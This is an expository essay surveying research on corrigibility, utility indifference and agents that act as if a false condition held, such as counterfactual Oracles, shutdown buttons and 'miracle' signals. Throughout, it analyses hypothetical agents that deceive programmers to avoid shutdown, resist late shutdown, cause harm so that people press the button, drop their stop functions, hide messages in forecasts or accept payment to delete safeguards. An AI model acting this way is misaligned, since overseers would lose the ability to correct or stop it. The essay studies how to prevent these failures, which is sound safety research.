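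According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual Oracle used it to speed up difficult work that people would otherwise do themselves. One entry asked it to predict the best posts on a forum for AI safety researchers, as they would have been if nobody had seen the prediction. This would give the researchers early access to something close to their own future work. Someone else asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate the researchers.

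*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from Yoshua Bengio's research group, applies a related idea to a proposed "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without having goals. Users would ask it how likely an event would be if its answer were deleted immediately. The answer doesn't actually have to be deleted, because the system is supposed to reason about the imaginary case directly. However, if that case contradicts the training data, the system's probabilities are undefined and any answer could appear valid.

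Heitzig objects that people who have read an answer know the assumption behind it is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes what would have happened if no one had read it, not what will happen. The toy company has the same complaint about its forecast of 100, and a more accurate Oracle would not resolve it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let the system predict the effects of its published answers. It trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after it publishes an answer affects that round of training. For each forecast the toy company might publish, the predictor would estimate the resulting sales, such as 110 for a forecast of 100 and 120 for a forecast of 120. Separate software then chooses which forecast to publish, following written rules that people can audit. The paper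 proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not happen to favour them. It argues for both assumptions but tests neither on a trained system.

Someone still has to write the rule for choosing among several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig suggests publishing a range, calculated by a fixed method that leaves the Oracle nothing to decide. In the simplest case, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the figure that repeated corrections would reach. For the toy company, this is 100 to 120. If shops react to the range as they would to some figure inside it, sales will be between 110 and 120, and the published forecast will be correct. In the startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the Oracle gives no answer, and the method gives a set of values that includes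 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer gives a range from 10% to 90%, which gives the founder very little information.

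## What the agent does once the evidence says the condition is false

The counterfactual Oracle shuts down before anyone reads its forecast. If it kept running, it would see shops changing their orders to match the forecast, which would be strong evidence that someone had read it. Yet it could still earn a reward only if nobody had read it. Other agents with an as-if belief can also get evidence that their condition is false, because designers often choose a condition that is very unlikely to hold. What the agent does next depends on whether worlds where the condition is false still affect its utility, and on whether the evidence leaves any chance that the condition holds.

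### A finite weight

Suppose the true odds of an audit are 1 to 99 and the audited worlds have a weight of 99. The claims agent acts as if the odds were even, so it reads the receipts. Then it sees evidence that is 1,000 times as probable without an audit as with one, which lowers the true odds to 1 to 99,000. The weight still raises these to as-if odds of 1 to 1,000, but that is too low to affect the choice, so the agent skims, as the original agent would.

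Much weaker evidence would also have made the agent skim the receipts. It reads them only while its as-if odds of an audit are above 1 to 4, so any evidence more than four times as probable without an audit as with one is enough. Designers can calculate how much contrary evidence would change the agent's choice by dividing its as-if odds by the odds at which the choice changes.

When the evidence shows that the condition is false, an agent with a finite weight stops acting as if it were true and goes back to maximizing its original utility. It doesn't need a strange explanation for what it has seen. The designers lose the behavior they wanted, but they can predict what the agent will do instead.

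### The likeliest exception

An agent with constant utility wherever X is false has nothing to go back to. Since only the worlds where X holds affect its choice, what matters is how probable those worlds are compared with one another. If S and T are two stories in which X is true, and E is the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E) / P(T | E) = [P(S) / P(T)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | T)]

Evidence that makes both stories a million times less probable does not change this ratio. The agent therefore keeps acting on the most likely story in which X is still true, however unlikely that story has become.

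Armstrong's Kennedy agent assigns the assassination a prior probability of zero. Once the shooting is over and nobody can influence it, this agent would make the same choices as one that knew the truth but had constant utility in every world with an assassination. Both would act as if the evidence had been faked in a cover-up and even the popular conspiracy theories were part of it, because those theories all agree that somebody killed the president.

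Suppose the agent at first considers a cover-up a billion times as probable as a miracle. In Armstrong's miracle, Lee Harvey Oswald fires and misses, and the president's head explodes at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. Suppose also that each investigation has a 90% chance of exposing a cover-up if there was one. Each investigation that finds nothing then divides the odds in favor of a cover-up by ten. After nine such investigations, the two explanations are equally probable, and after twelve, the miracle is 1,000 times as probable as the cover-up.

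The agent's predictions improve before it stops believing in the cover-up. Conspirators who have faked so much evidence will probably fake the next piece too, so the agent comes to expect new evidence of an assassination, just as everyone else does. Once it accepts a miracle instead, that miracle suggests there may be others. The agent looks for them, finds none, and settles on a single miracle that will never happen again. A reply under Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent's errors are worst after a moderate amount of investigation. Most people could disbelieve in the assassination with little effect on their lives, and a massive investigation leaves the agent with one harmless false belief.

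A reader asked whether the agent would ever question its own sanity. The answer was that an expected-utility maximiser need not have a model of itself, and that it changes its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which cannot change a prior of zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes refuses to assign a prior of zero even to perfect extrasensory perception, because no amount of evidence could then change an ideal reasoner's mind.

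Jaynes also describes how reasonable people respond to evidence for something they consider nearly impossible. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter, he discusses an experiment in which Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance alone would give about 7,420, which is almost 26 standard deviations lower. Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because he thought a recording error or a trick with a hidden mirror was more probable. The Kennedy agent reasons the same way about reports of the assassination. But Jaynes gave telepathy odds of about one to ten billion, so evidence that ruled out every error and trick could eventually have persuaded him.

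### When no exception is left

If the evidence could not occur when X is true, every action has the same expected utility. Suppose the company publishes the audit list and the claims agent is completely certain that the list is accurate. For a claim that isn't on the list, reading the receipts, skimming them and burning them each score 5, while the belief-altered agent's scores are undefined.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot never becomes certain that nobody checked, and a careful reasoner would rarely be that certain about any fact. Many statisticians advise against assigning zero probability to anything except a logical contradiction, advice that Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule.

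Rounding can produce a tie even when the agent is not completely certain. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If the constant is 5 and the probability of an audit falls to one in 10¹⁷, reading the receipts should score slightly more than 5 and skimming slightly less, but the computer rounds both scores to exactly 5. If the constant is zero, the scores are 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 0, which stay distinct. The choice of constant makes no difference in the theorem, but it can determine whether a real program still ranks one action above the other.

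Once the evidence rules out a miracle, an agent that cares only about miracles values all its actions equally, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. A program that takes the first of several equally good actions will do whatever its programmers happened to list first. One that chooses at random may burn the receipts. A trained system would probably keep its old habits. In the discussion of *An Oracle standard trick*, a post in which Armstrong recommends that Oracles act by default as if their messages go unread, one commenter expected such an agent to fall into a "catatonic state". Another thought this would be a good way for the safety measure to fail, since an Oracle that does nothing can't manipulate anyone. Designers who want the agent to shut down have to make that the rule for ties.

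Philosophers and logicians have worked out how to reason from an event that had a probability of zero. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) describes functions that take conditional probability as basic, so a probability can be conditional on an event whose own probability is zero. Joseph Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares these functions with ordered lists of probability distributions. An agent with such a list uses a later distribution only when the earlier ones leave a question undecided.

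The designers could make a belief-altered agent put certainty of an audit first and accurate beliefs second. A reweighted agent would match this if it broke ties by its original utility. Both agents would then skim every claim missing from the published list. If the designers want careful work on those claims too, they need a different tie-breaker, such as a small reward for reading receipts that counts only when everything else is equal.

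### After the "ON" signal arrives

Armstrong's wire through a noisy gas was meant to keep an agent from ever seeing evidence that rules out the condition. The first AI has constant utility unless a miracle replaces the signal with 100 random bits, so it acts as if the second AI will stay off. Then, as it expected, it sees the code for "ON" come out of the wire. The only worlds that still count are those in which the signal was "ON" and the random bits that replaced it happened to match. The second AI is running in those worlds too, so the first AI switches to acting as if the second AI is on.

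The first AI knows from the start that it will almost certainly have to do this. Suppose it spends a day preparing to run a factory, either alone or with the second AI. The table shows the value of each preparation under the first AI's original utility, assuming it acts as well as it can afterwards, whatever happens.

| | Second AI stays off | Second AI turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare to work alone | 8 | 3 |
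| Prepare to share the work | 2 | 10 |

The original agent, expecting "ON", would prepare to share the work. The modified agent prepares to work alone, because it counts these figures only if there is a miracle, and in that case the second AI almost certainly stays off. When "ON" arrives, the modified agent starts sharing the work, but it has wasted a day, and its original utility is 3 instead of 10.

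If ε is the probability of a miracle, the AI will reverse with probability about 1 − ε, but its choices affect its utility in only about ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the possible worlds where it reverses. The probability that it won't reverse is only about ε, but its choices affect its utility in all of those worlds. Like someone who insures a house against fire, the AI prepares for something it doesn't expect. But the homeowner minds having paid for nothing if there is no fire, whereas wasted preparation doesn't change the AI's utility.

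The AI's goals stay the same when it reverses course. From the start, its best plan is to prepare to work alone and to switch if "ON" arrives, so it has no reason to stop itself from switching. But it has almost no reason to protect its ability to switch. Suppose it needs a cable to work with the second AI, and could gain a millionth of a point by selling the cable beforehand. In the worlds that count toward its reward, there is only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that it will need the cable, so it sells. Armstrong wanted an AI that would react sensibly when the condition turned out to be false. This AI does the best it can with the resources it has left, but it may have few.

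A reader expected the AI to stop or go to standby, since it would see that no miracle had happened. The reply was that the AI can't tell an "ON" that got through from an "ON" that random bits reproduced by chance. If it could, every action would be equally good, and what it did would depend on how it breaks ties.

### A faulty sensor

Armstrong assumes that the first AI reads the wire correctly. The probability of a random match is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. Suppose the sensor has a one-in-a-billion chance of reporting "ON" when the wire carried something else, perhaps because it displays the code that the designers sent instead of the one that arrived. Among the worlds with a miracle, a faulty sensor is then more than 10²¹ times as probable as a random match. The AI would therefore act as if the sensor were wrong and the second AI were still off, so it wouldn't reverse.

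More sensors would help if they failed independently.

| Sensors reporting "ON" | Chance that all are wrong | Compared with a random match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10²¹ times as probable |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹² times as probable |
| 3 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1,300 times as probable |
| 4 | 10⁻³⁶ | 800,000 times less probable |

Four sensors would be enough, but real sensors share power supplies, software and engineers. If there is a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of a single fault making them all display the expected code, adding more sensors can't make a random match the more likely explanation. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in other fields. Allowing for a small chance of systemic failure made high confidence very hard to reach, and showed that some analyses of cryptographic tests had underestimated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

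The first AI might later see the second AI at work. A faulty sensor on the wire wouldn't explain that, but engineers might, for example, have found the wrong code, reinstalled the second AI and started it by hand, which is also far more probable than a random match. The first AI would then cooperate with the second, but it would expect the engineers to be investigating a miracle. Like the Kennedy agent, it would go through several wrong explanations, some of which would lead it to behave almost normally.

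A shorter code would make the reversal more reliable. Random bits match a 20-bit code about one time in a million, which is roughly 950 times as probable as the sensor fault, so the AI would accept that the second AI was on. The drawback is that, before the signal, the AI would act as if the chance of "ON" were one in a million instead of practically zero.

### Back channels and changed pasts

In a comment on the Kennedy post, V_V suggested that an Oracle designed to act as if its message went unread could infer that the message gets out by some other route, such as users reading its mind or questioning an identical copy whose answers always match its own. V_V concluded that planting false beliefs can't give anyone reliable control. Armstrong answered that he wasn't planting any, because the Oracle knows that people will probably read its message. Another commenter replied that this didn't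 remove the problem. If a false belief would make an agent write for mind readers, an agent that behaves exactly as if it held that belief will do the same.

Armstrong answered that the Oracle would do so only after seeing evidence that people had read its message. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a back channel lets people read the message even if the random process erases it. When the Oracle writes the message, nearly all the worlds that count have no back channel, so it has little to gain by writing for mind readers. If it then sees people acting on a message that was erased, or that it must treat as erased, nearly all the worlds that still count have a back channel.

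This answer works as long as manipulation reduces the Oracle's reward. If it doesn't, the Oracle might still hide a message in the last digits of a forecast, as the colluding Oracles could, for a one-in-a-million chance that a mind reader would see it.

The same commenter warned that the agent might try to make X true. In the Kennedy case this would mean changing the past, which seems extremely improbable, but enough investigation can make a perfect cover-up seem just as improbable. Suppose the agent can earn up to 10 points in worlds without an assassination and 0 in the rest, and that it gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some unknown physics that would let it undo the shooting. While the probability of a cover-up is one in a million, the agent expects far more reward from planning for a cover-up. Once the evidence has reduced the probability of every other story without an assassination to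 10⁻³⁰, the expected reward from trying to undo the shooting is ten billion times that from planning for those stories. An agent that was certain it couldn't influence X would never try this, but if its model leaves even a tiny chance of doing so, contrary evidence can make that chance the main factor in its plans.

### Resetting an Oracle

Armstrong's remedy for Oracles is to turn them off before they see evidence that X is probably false, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do with the counterfactual Oracle. Both objections depend on what an agent does after seeing that evidence, so neither applies to this Oracle.

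The designers have to shut the agent down before it sees evidence that the condition is false. *An Oracle standard trick* considers an Oracle whose score depends on how its first reader reacts, so somebody has to read the answer. The designers isolate the reader and make the Oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before the reader can speak to anyone else. They would need to end the episode before the Oracle could see the reader walk out alive. An Oracle that saw this might also resist a late shutdown, because it could have rewards left to earn in the worlds that still counted and would lose them if it were turned off.

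The Oracle doesn't have to forget anything between episodes, even that people read its last 500 answers, because a separate random draw determines whether the next one is erased. V_V argued that a smart Oracle would work out that nobody builds an Oracle without wanting to read its messages. That would be strong evidence against the condition "nobody ever reads anything I write", even if the Oracle were reset before every episode, but it is no evidence about the next draw.

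Repeated use of an Oracle can still make the condition stranger. A comment on *An Oracle standard trick* pointed out that the more people have relied on an Oracle, the more its disappearance would disrupt the world it has to predict. A company that had planned around an Oracle's forecasts for ten years might panic in a month without one, and the Oracle would then forecast sales during that panic. Occasional erasures reduce this disruption, because a company that loses one forecast in a hundred has to learn to manage without it.

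### Agents that keep running

Resetting does little to help with an agent that has to keep running. Armstrong accepted this, writing that agents other than Oracles might have to behave more like the one that disbelieves in the assassination. He also saw that near-normal predictions are a problem for anyone who wants to control an agent forever with one false fact, because the fact eventually stops affecting what the agent does.

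The claims agent could escape control in this way. Suppose a draw on 1 January gives a 1% chance that an auditor will open every claim that year, and the agent's utility is constant in years without a full audit. One auditor in 1,000 signs claims without reading them, and skimming is then worth 10, the same as when nobody looks. The other auditors catch every padded claim, and the company announces 90% of the penalties.

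During the spring, the agent sees colleagues' padded claims go through without any announcement. Each is ten times as likely with a careless auditor as with an attentive one. After three, the agent acts as if the auditor were equally likely to be either, and it still reads the receipts. After the fourth, it acts as if there were a 91% chance that the auditor is careless. Skimming is then worth 9.1 and reading only 8, so it skims. It knows that the claims almost certainly went through because there is no full audit, since the chance of one is now about one in 90,000. It skims even though it is acting as if an auditor will open every claim, as its designers intended.

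A separate draw for each claim would prevent this. If the agent's utility is constant only for claims that no auditor opens, it can explain a colleague's unpunished claim by the 99% chance that nobody opened it. It would keep reading receipts until it had seen more than 900 padded claims go unpunished. By then auditors should have opened about nine of them, so the agent would have good reason to think the auditors were careless. Designers can therefore give long-running agents much of the benefit of a reset without turning them off, if they can divide the work into short tasks with a fresh condition for each.

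Some work doesn't divide so neatly. A research agent meant to act for a year as if a second AI were off will keep finding signs that it is on. Armstrong suggested using corrigibility to change an agent's motives when this happens, which requires a way of changing them that the agent won't resist. He also argued in *An Oracle standard trick* that an as-if belief should survive an AI's attempts to improve itself, because it is part of what the AI values rather than an oddity in how it makes decisions. This is a problem for a long-running agent, since a more capable version with the same values would still act on whatever strange explanation of the evidence remained.

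A finite weight may be a better choice for such an agent. Suppose the weight on miracles gives the first AI as-if odds of a million to one in favor of the wire carrying random bits. It prepares for the second AI to stay off. Because the sensor rarely fails, a report of "ON" is a billion times as probable without a miracle as with one. The report lowers the as-if odds to 1 to 1,000, and the AI accepts that the signal got through normally. Designers need a weight large enough for the as-if belief to survive any evidence the agent sees while the belief is supposed to last, but small enough for later evidence to end it when intended. If strong evidence arrives too early, no weight will do both. Once the as-if belief ends, the agent also returns to its original utility. An Oracle with a finite weight would then regain its reason to manipulate its readers, so its designers would still have to shut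 it down before that happened.

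## When the agent can influence the condition

An agent cannot influence a random draw, but many conditions designers care about depend on what the agent does. People press a shutdown button because of something the agent did, and auditors open claims that look odd. An agent that can change the probability of X usually has a reason to do so. Whether it tries to raise or lower that probability depends on a constant that made no difference when X was unriggable.

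### Where the designers put zero

Suppose an agent has a constant utility of 0 in every world without X and expects a utility of 10 in the worlds with X. If X has a probability of 1%, the agent's expected utility is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. An action that raises the probability to 2% adds another 0.1, as much as the agent could expect from all its ordinary work, so it tries to make X happen. If the constant were 15 instead of 0, the same action would lower its expected utility by 0.05, and it would try to prevent X. The agent has no reason to do either only if the constant is 10.

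A finite weight causes the same problem. Adding 1 to every utility makes no difference to an ordinary agent. But if the designers then multiply utility by 100 wherever X holds, the added 1 becomes 100 in worlds with X and stays 1 in the others, which makes X more attractive by 99. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so designers who haven't thought about where to put it may build an agent that seeks X or avoids X.

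*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for a shutdown button. In its model, an agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, which rewards it for stopping safely, if somebody does. If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving its programmers. If the payoff is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

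In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated the problem with an agent that builds cars in a factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car and can earn points only by building electric cars. In each step, it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for a later press when an electric car was worth less than 2 points after the press, for an earlier press when it was worth more than 2, and for neither when it was worth exactly 2.

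### Balancing the two cases

*Utility vs Probability* suggests choosing a balancing constant so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not X happens. This constant is 10 in the first example. The post also gives two limitations of the method.

The designers can't calculate the constant without knowing what the agent believes, because the 10 is an expectation based on the agent's own probabilities. Multiplying a utility by 100 doesn't require that knowledge. The constant also changes over time. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown might win the lottery, and it would then lose much more by being shut down.

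The other limit appears when the agent learns something relevant before X is settled. In Armstrong's example, a gambler the agent dislikes bets on a coin toss. Suppose the agent's utility is 10 if the gambler loses and 6 if the gambler wins, and the gambler is equally likely to bet on heads or tails. Before the bet, heads and tails are both worth 8 to the agent. Once the gambler bets on heads, heads is worth 6 and tails 10. If the agent could then make tails ten percentage points more likely, its expected utility would rise by 0.4.

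The method in Armstrong's 2010 report deals with this by balancing the rewards separately for each history that leads up to the toss. When the coin lands heads, the agent gets 4 extra points if the gambler bet on heads and loses 4 points if the gambler bet on tails. Whichever bet the gambler made, the agent then has no incentive to influence how the coin lands. It still has an incentive to get the gambler to bet on heads, because it plans as if the coin will land tails.

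The agent doesn't have to tell all the histories apart at the start. Armstrong proved that if X is independent of everything before it, the agent can balance a group of histories together and refine the correction later. But if the agent works out in advance how X will turn out, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Pressing the button to escape bad luck

Soares and colleagues applied balancing to the button itself, which the agent can influence. Let *a* be the agent's first action, U_N its normal utility and U_S its shutdown utility. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus the correction

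f(*a*) = E(U_N | no press, *a*) − E(U_S | press, *a*)

The first term pays the agent what it could have expected if nobody had pressed. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. Its overall expected utility is

P(press | *a*) [E(U_S | press, *a*) + f(*a*)] + P(no press | *a*) E(U_N | no press, *a*)

and substituting for f(*a*) reduces this to E(U_N | no press, *a*). The probability of a press has dropped out. After a press the agent shuts down as it should, because nothing it does then can change the correction.

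Before the press, though, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, and it can exploit this. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss or build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10.

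| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, as compensation for the press | 10 |

The agent builds the arm, which Fallenstein compared to an "infinite improbability drive" because the agent acts as though it could make unlikely events happen. It would value a lottery ticket as a certain win if it could also build a device that pressed the button whenever the ticket lost. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button. If people tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency.

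The fixed-odds agent, which ignores the real probability of X, has a similar flaw. An article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that always gives a button press a weight of 25%. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. If the AI commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, and only then, a hit can happen only in the case that counts for 25%. The AI therefore acts as if its commitment had reduced the danger from 99% to 25%.

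Armstrong's own version balances the result of a random event, such as one that decides whether the signal from the button gets through. The agent can't make this event depend on a lottery, so it can't use the trick. But it still plans as if the signal will be blocked, and Soares and colleagues object that this makes it take bad gambles. In Fallenstein's example, the agent makes sure that someone presses its button, then bets a businessperson everything it owns that the signal won't get through, and almost certainly loses.

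### A shutdown system nobody maintains

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might prevent the trick with the arm, but they considered another flaw harder to fix. Suppose the balanced agent is writing software for the cranes on a building site, and making the cranes stop when somebody presses the button would delay the work slightly.

| | Cranes obey the button | Cranes ignore the button |
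|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction after a press | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction would grow to offset any damage the cranes did after someone pressed the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent won't give up even a little normal utility to keep its shutdown behaviour working as it builds new systems or rewrites its own code.

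This follows because the designers wanted an agent that behaves exactly like a normal one until somebody presses the button. A normal agent that expected no press wouldn't use any resources to prepare for one.

### Replacing the event

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead have designers replace the event that the agent can influence with one that it can't. Their concert robot needs this because it hands out the wristbands that determine its later reward for serving drinks.

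The policy counterfactual replaces X with an event Y, which is that X would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy π₀. Let *h* be the agent's history so far and *s* a possible starting state of the world, including facts that the agent can't see. Then

P(Y | *h*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*) P(X | *s*, π₀)

where the sum runs over all starting states. The agent can learn more about *s* but can't change it, and the last factor depends only on the default policy. Y is therefore unriggable.

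For the robot, X is "the guest has a wristband", and the default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Under that policy, all the adults and none of the minors would get wristbands, so Y amounts to "the guest is an adult". The robot earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not the guest has a wristband. Proposition 9 shows that the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The default policy has a poor average reward of −1, but the robot never has to follow it.

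The drawback is that people can no longer use X to control the agent. Suppose X is a press of the shutdown button and the default policy is to do nothing. If the agent had done nothing, people would have had no reason to press the button. An agent that caused a disaster could then ignore a real press, because its reward would depend on whether people would have pressed the button under the default policy.

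The causal counterfactual lets people keep that control. The designers want the agent to pursue a reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. They find two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, that meet these conditions:

- After any history, Y₁ is no more probable than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely. The same holds for Y₀ and not-X.
- Y₁ is independent of R₁, and Y₀ is independent of R₀.
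- After any history, at least one of Y₁ and Y₀ is still possible.

The agent gets R₁ if Y₁ happens, R₀ if Y₀ happens, and nothing otherwise. If X becomes certain whatever the agent does, the first condition makes the probability of Y₀ zero. Only R₁ can then affect the agent's choices, so it pursues R₁. If not-X becomes certain, it pursues R₀ for the same reason.

At the concert, the two events are "a human checks this guest, who has valid ID" and "a human checks this guest, who has none". Serving a drink earns 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. At the door, the robot can't influence either event, so it considers only the door penalties and judges guests by their looks. At the bar, a guest who still has a wristband can't be a minor whom a human has checked, so the robot serves anyone wearing one. Proposition 12 shows that the robot again gives wristbands and drinks only to guests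 it believes are adults. Serving a guest who looked adult at the door is worth only 2/299, or about 0.007, because a human probably didn't check.

Suitable events are harder to find for a shutdown button. Designers could use rare, random glitches that press the button or block it, regardless of what people do. But someone who presses a button and finds that it doesn't work will behave differently from someone who never wanted to press it. The agent would plan for the wrong reaction and might try to manipulate it.

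### Acting as if something else set the button

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, an improvement that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent works out how well an action would do if an outside force set the button to "pressed", and how well the same action would do if that force set the button to "unpressed". It then combines the two results in proportions that its action can't change.

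If an outside force leaves the button unpressed, we learn nothing about how a coin landed. The toss is therefore worth 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to build it. The method also makes the agent prepare for the button being pressed. If the crane agent gives both cases equal weight, cranes that obey the button are worth (99 + 0) / 2 = 49.5 and cranes that ignore it are worth (100 − 1,000) / 2 = −450, so the agent writes the stop function.

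Carey and Everitt note that such an agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed. It won't deceive them to avoid shutdown, but it gains nothing by telling them about a fault that would make them want to press the button. Their definition of a controllable agent therefore requires it to ensure that people ask for shutdown whenever they need to. The Arbital article raises a different concern, that the agent ignores real connections between the button and other events and so might treat what is happening as almost impossible.

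### Balancing from the moment of the press

Holtman kept the balancing term but changed how the agent calculates it. When people press the button in the car factory, the agent gets the reward it could have expected from continuing under its old reward function, minus what it expects under the new one. It calculates both amounts from the situation at the moment of the press. If an arm pressed the button after a coin landed tails, the agent would get only the value of continuing after tails, which is 0, so it would gain nothing by building the arm. The calculation also works when the agent is certain that a press is coming.

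With this correction, the simulated agent stopped lobbying but still planned as if petrol production would continue. Just before the press in one run, it interrupted production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. In another run, it could have prevented the later loss of electric car production by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't. It lost electric car production soon after the press and then built nothing, because it would have lost 2 points for each petrol car.

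Holtman solved the maintenance problem by adding a penalty to the agent's normal reward. The agent loses 10,000 points whenever an agent with the shutdown reward would expect to earn less than 5 points from the current situation. Because the penalty is part of the normal reward, the correction doesn't cancel it, and the agent gave up the car. But the penalty covers only what the shutdown reward measures. Because that reward counts finished cars, the agent would have no reason to put a stop function on a machine that builds only engines. Holtman assumes that capable agents will usually want to be able to stop their own machines anyway.

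The proof that this design works also assumes that nothing in the world reacts differently to the agent's different reward functions. Without that assumption, the agent has an incentive to build a device that will sabotage electric car production if it ever detects an agent with the pure shutdown reward. The real agent has a combined reward function, so it never sets off the device. But the device lowers the reward a pure shutdown agent would get, and since the correction subtracts that amount, the real agent gets a larger reward from the correction and lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman removed this incentive by changing the calculation so that the device could not tell the two agents apart.

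Small incentives can also upset exact indifference. The factory agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, but was willing to do either when doing so increased production by 1%. Holtman recommends designing the button so that interfering with it reduces the agent's production.

### Alternatives to indifference

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts indifference with a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved even slightly, whereas an agent with a preferential gap may still prefer neither. Someone torn between two careers, for example, often remains torn after a small rise in one of the salaries. Thornley also proved that the shutdown problem extends beyond agents that maximise expected utility. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer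 that the shutdown button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to bring about the outcome it prefers.

Designers can also rank an agent's goals instead of balancing them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's ordinary task last, below separate utilities for safety. Such an agent won't reduce the predicted chance that a shutdown succeeds, however much this would help with the task, so the crane agent would accept any delay to include the stop function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

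Ranking has drawbacks too. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that put protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that one ranked design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the agent stopping.

Some researchers question whether an agent that wants to be shut down is a problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes building one, which amounts to deliberately setting the payoff for shutdown too high. If the agent can reach its own off-button, it will press it. If it can't, it might manipulate people into pressing it, but Goldstein argues that this is less dangerous than Soares and colleagues feared. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, because people may want an agent to encourage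 shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

Other work keeps the original aims. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the shutdown button being pressed, and otherwise pursues the goal. An extension of the method covers any new agents that the agent creates. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

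### Whether the agent would keep its weights

An agent that can rewrite its own code judges each change by its current utility function, so it has an ordinary reason to keep fixed weights. With a weight of 100 on checked worlds, the agent in the shortcut example scores 0 for careful work and −9.01 for the shortcut. If it removed the weight, its later self would take the shortcut, so the change would lower its score by 9.01 points under its current utility function. An agent with constant utility outside X would resist a change that made it careless where X holds, but would be indifferent to one that affected only what it did after learning that X was false.

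Compensating payments are less secure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use one, which they call a corrective reward, to move an agent smoothly from an old reward function R to a new one R′. Just after the change, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could expect under the old function and V(R′) is what it actually expects under the new one. Before the change, the expected total of R′ and C is V*(R), so the agent pursues R. Afterwards it has already received C, so it pursues R′.

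The concert robot could switch from the door reward to the bar reward in this way. Each wristband it gives out adds a sale worth 1 at the bar and lowers the corrective reward by 1, so it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward by deleting C, so it has no reason to protect C.

They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R′) instead of V(R′), which should make C more stable. If ε were above 1/297, the robot would go back to giving everyone a wristband, because giving one to a guest who looks young increases the expected penalty by only 1/300 but makes a sale 99 percentage points more likely.

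Holtman thinks Soares and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether an agent would preserve its shutdown behaviour. Their model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent can't have a reason to protect it. Holtman's factory agent could rewrite its reward function, and it refused changes that would have made it choose differently later.

However, the agent would agree to delete the balancing term if offered enough free petrol cars. It turned down four but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, it took about 5,000 cars to make the agent agree. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote excessive resources to protection against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since the agent would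 give in to even an implausible threat to change its reward function.

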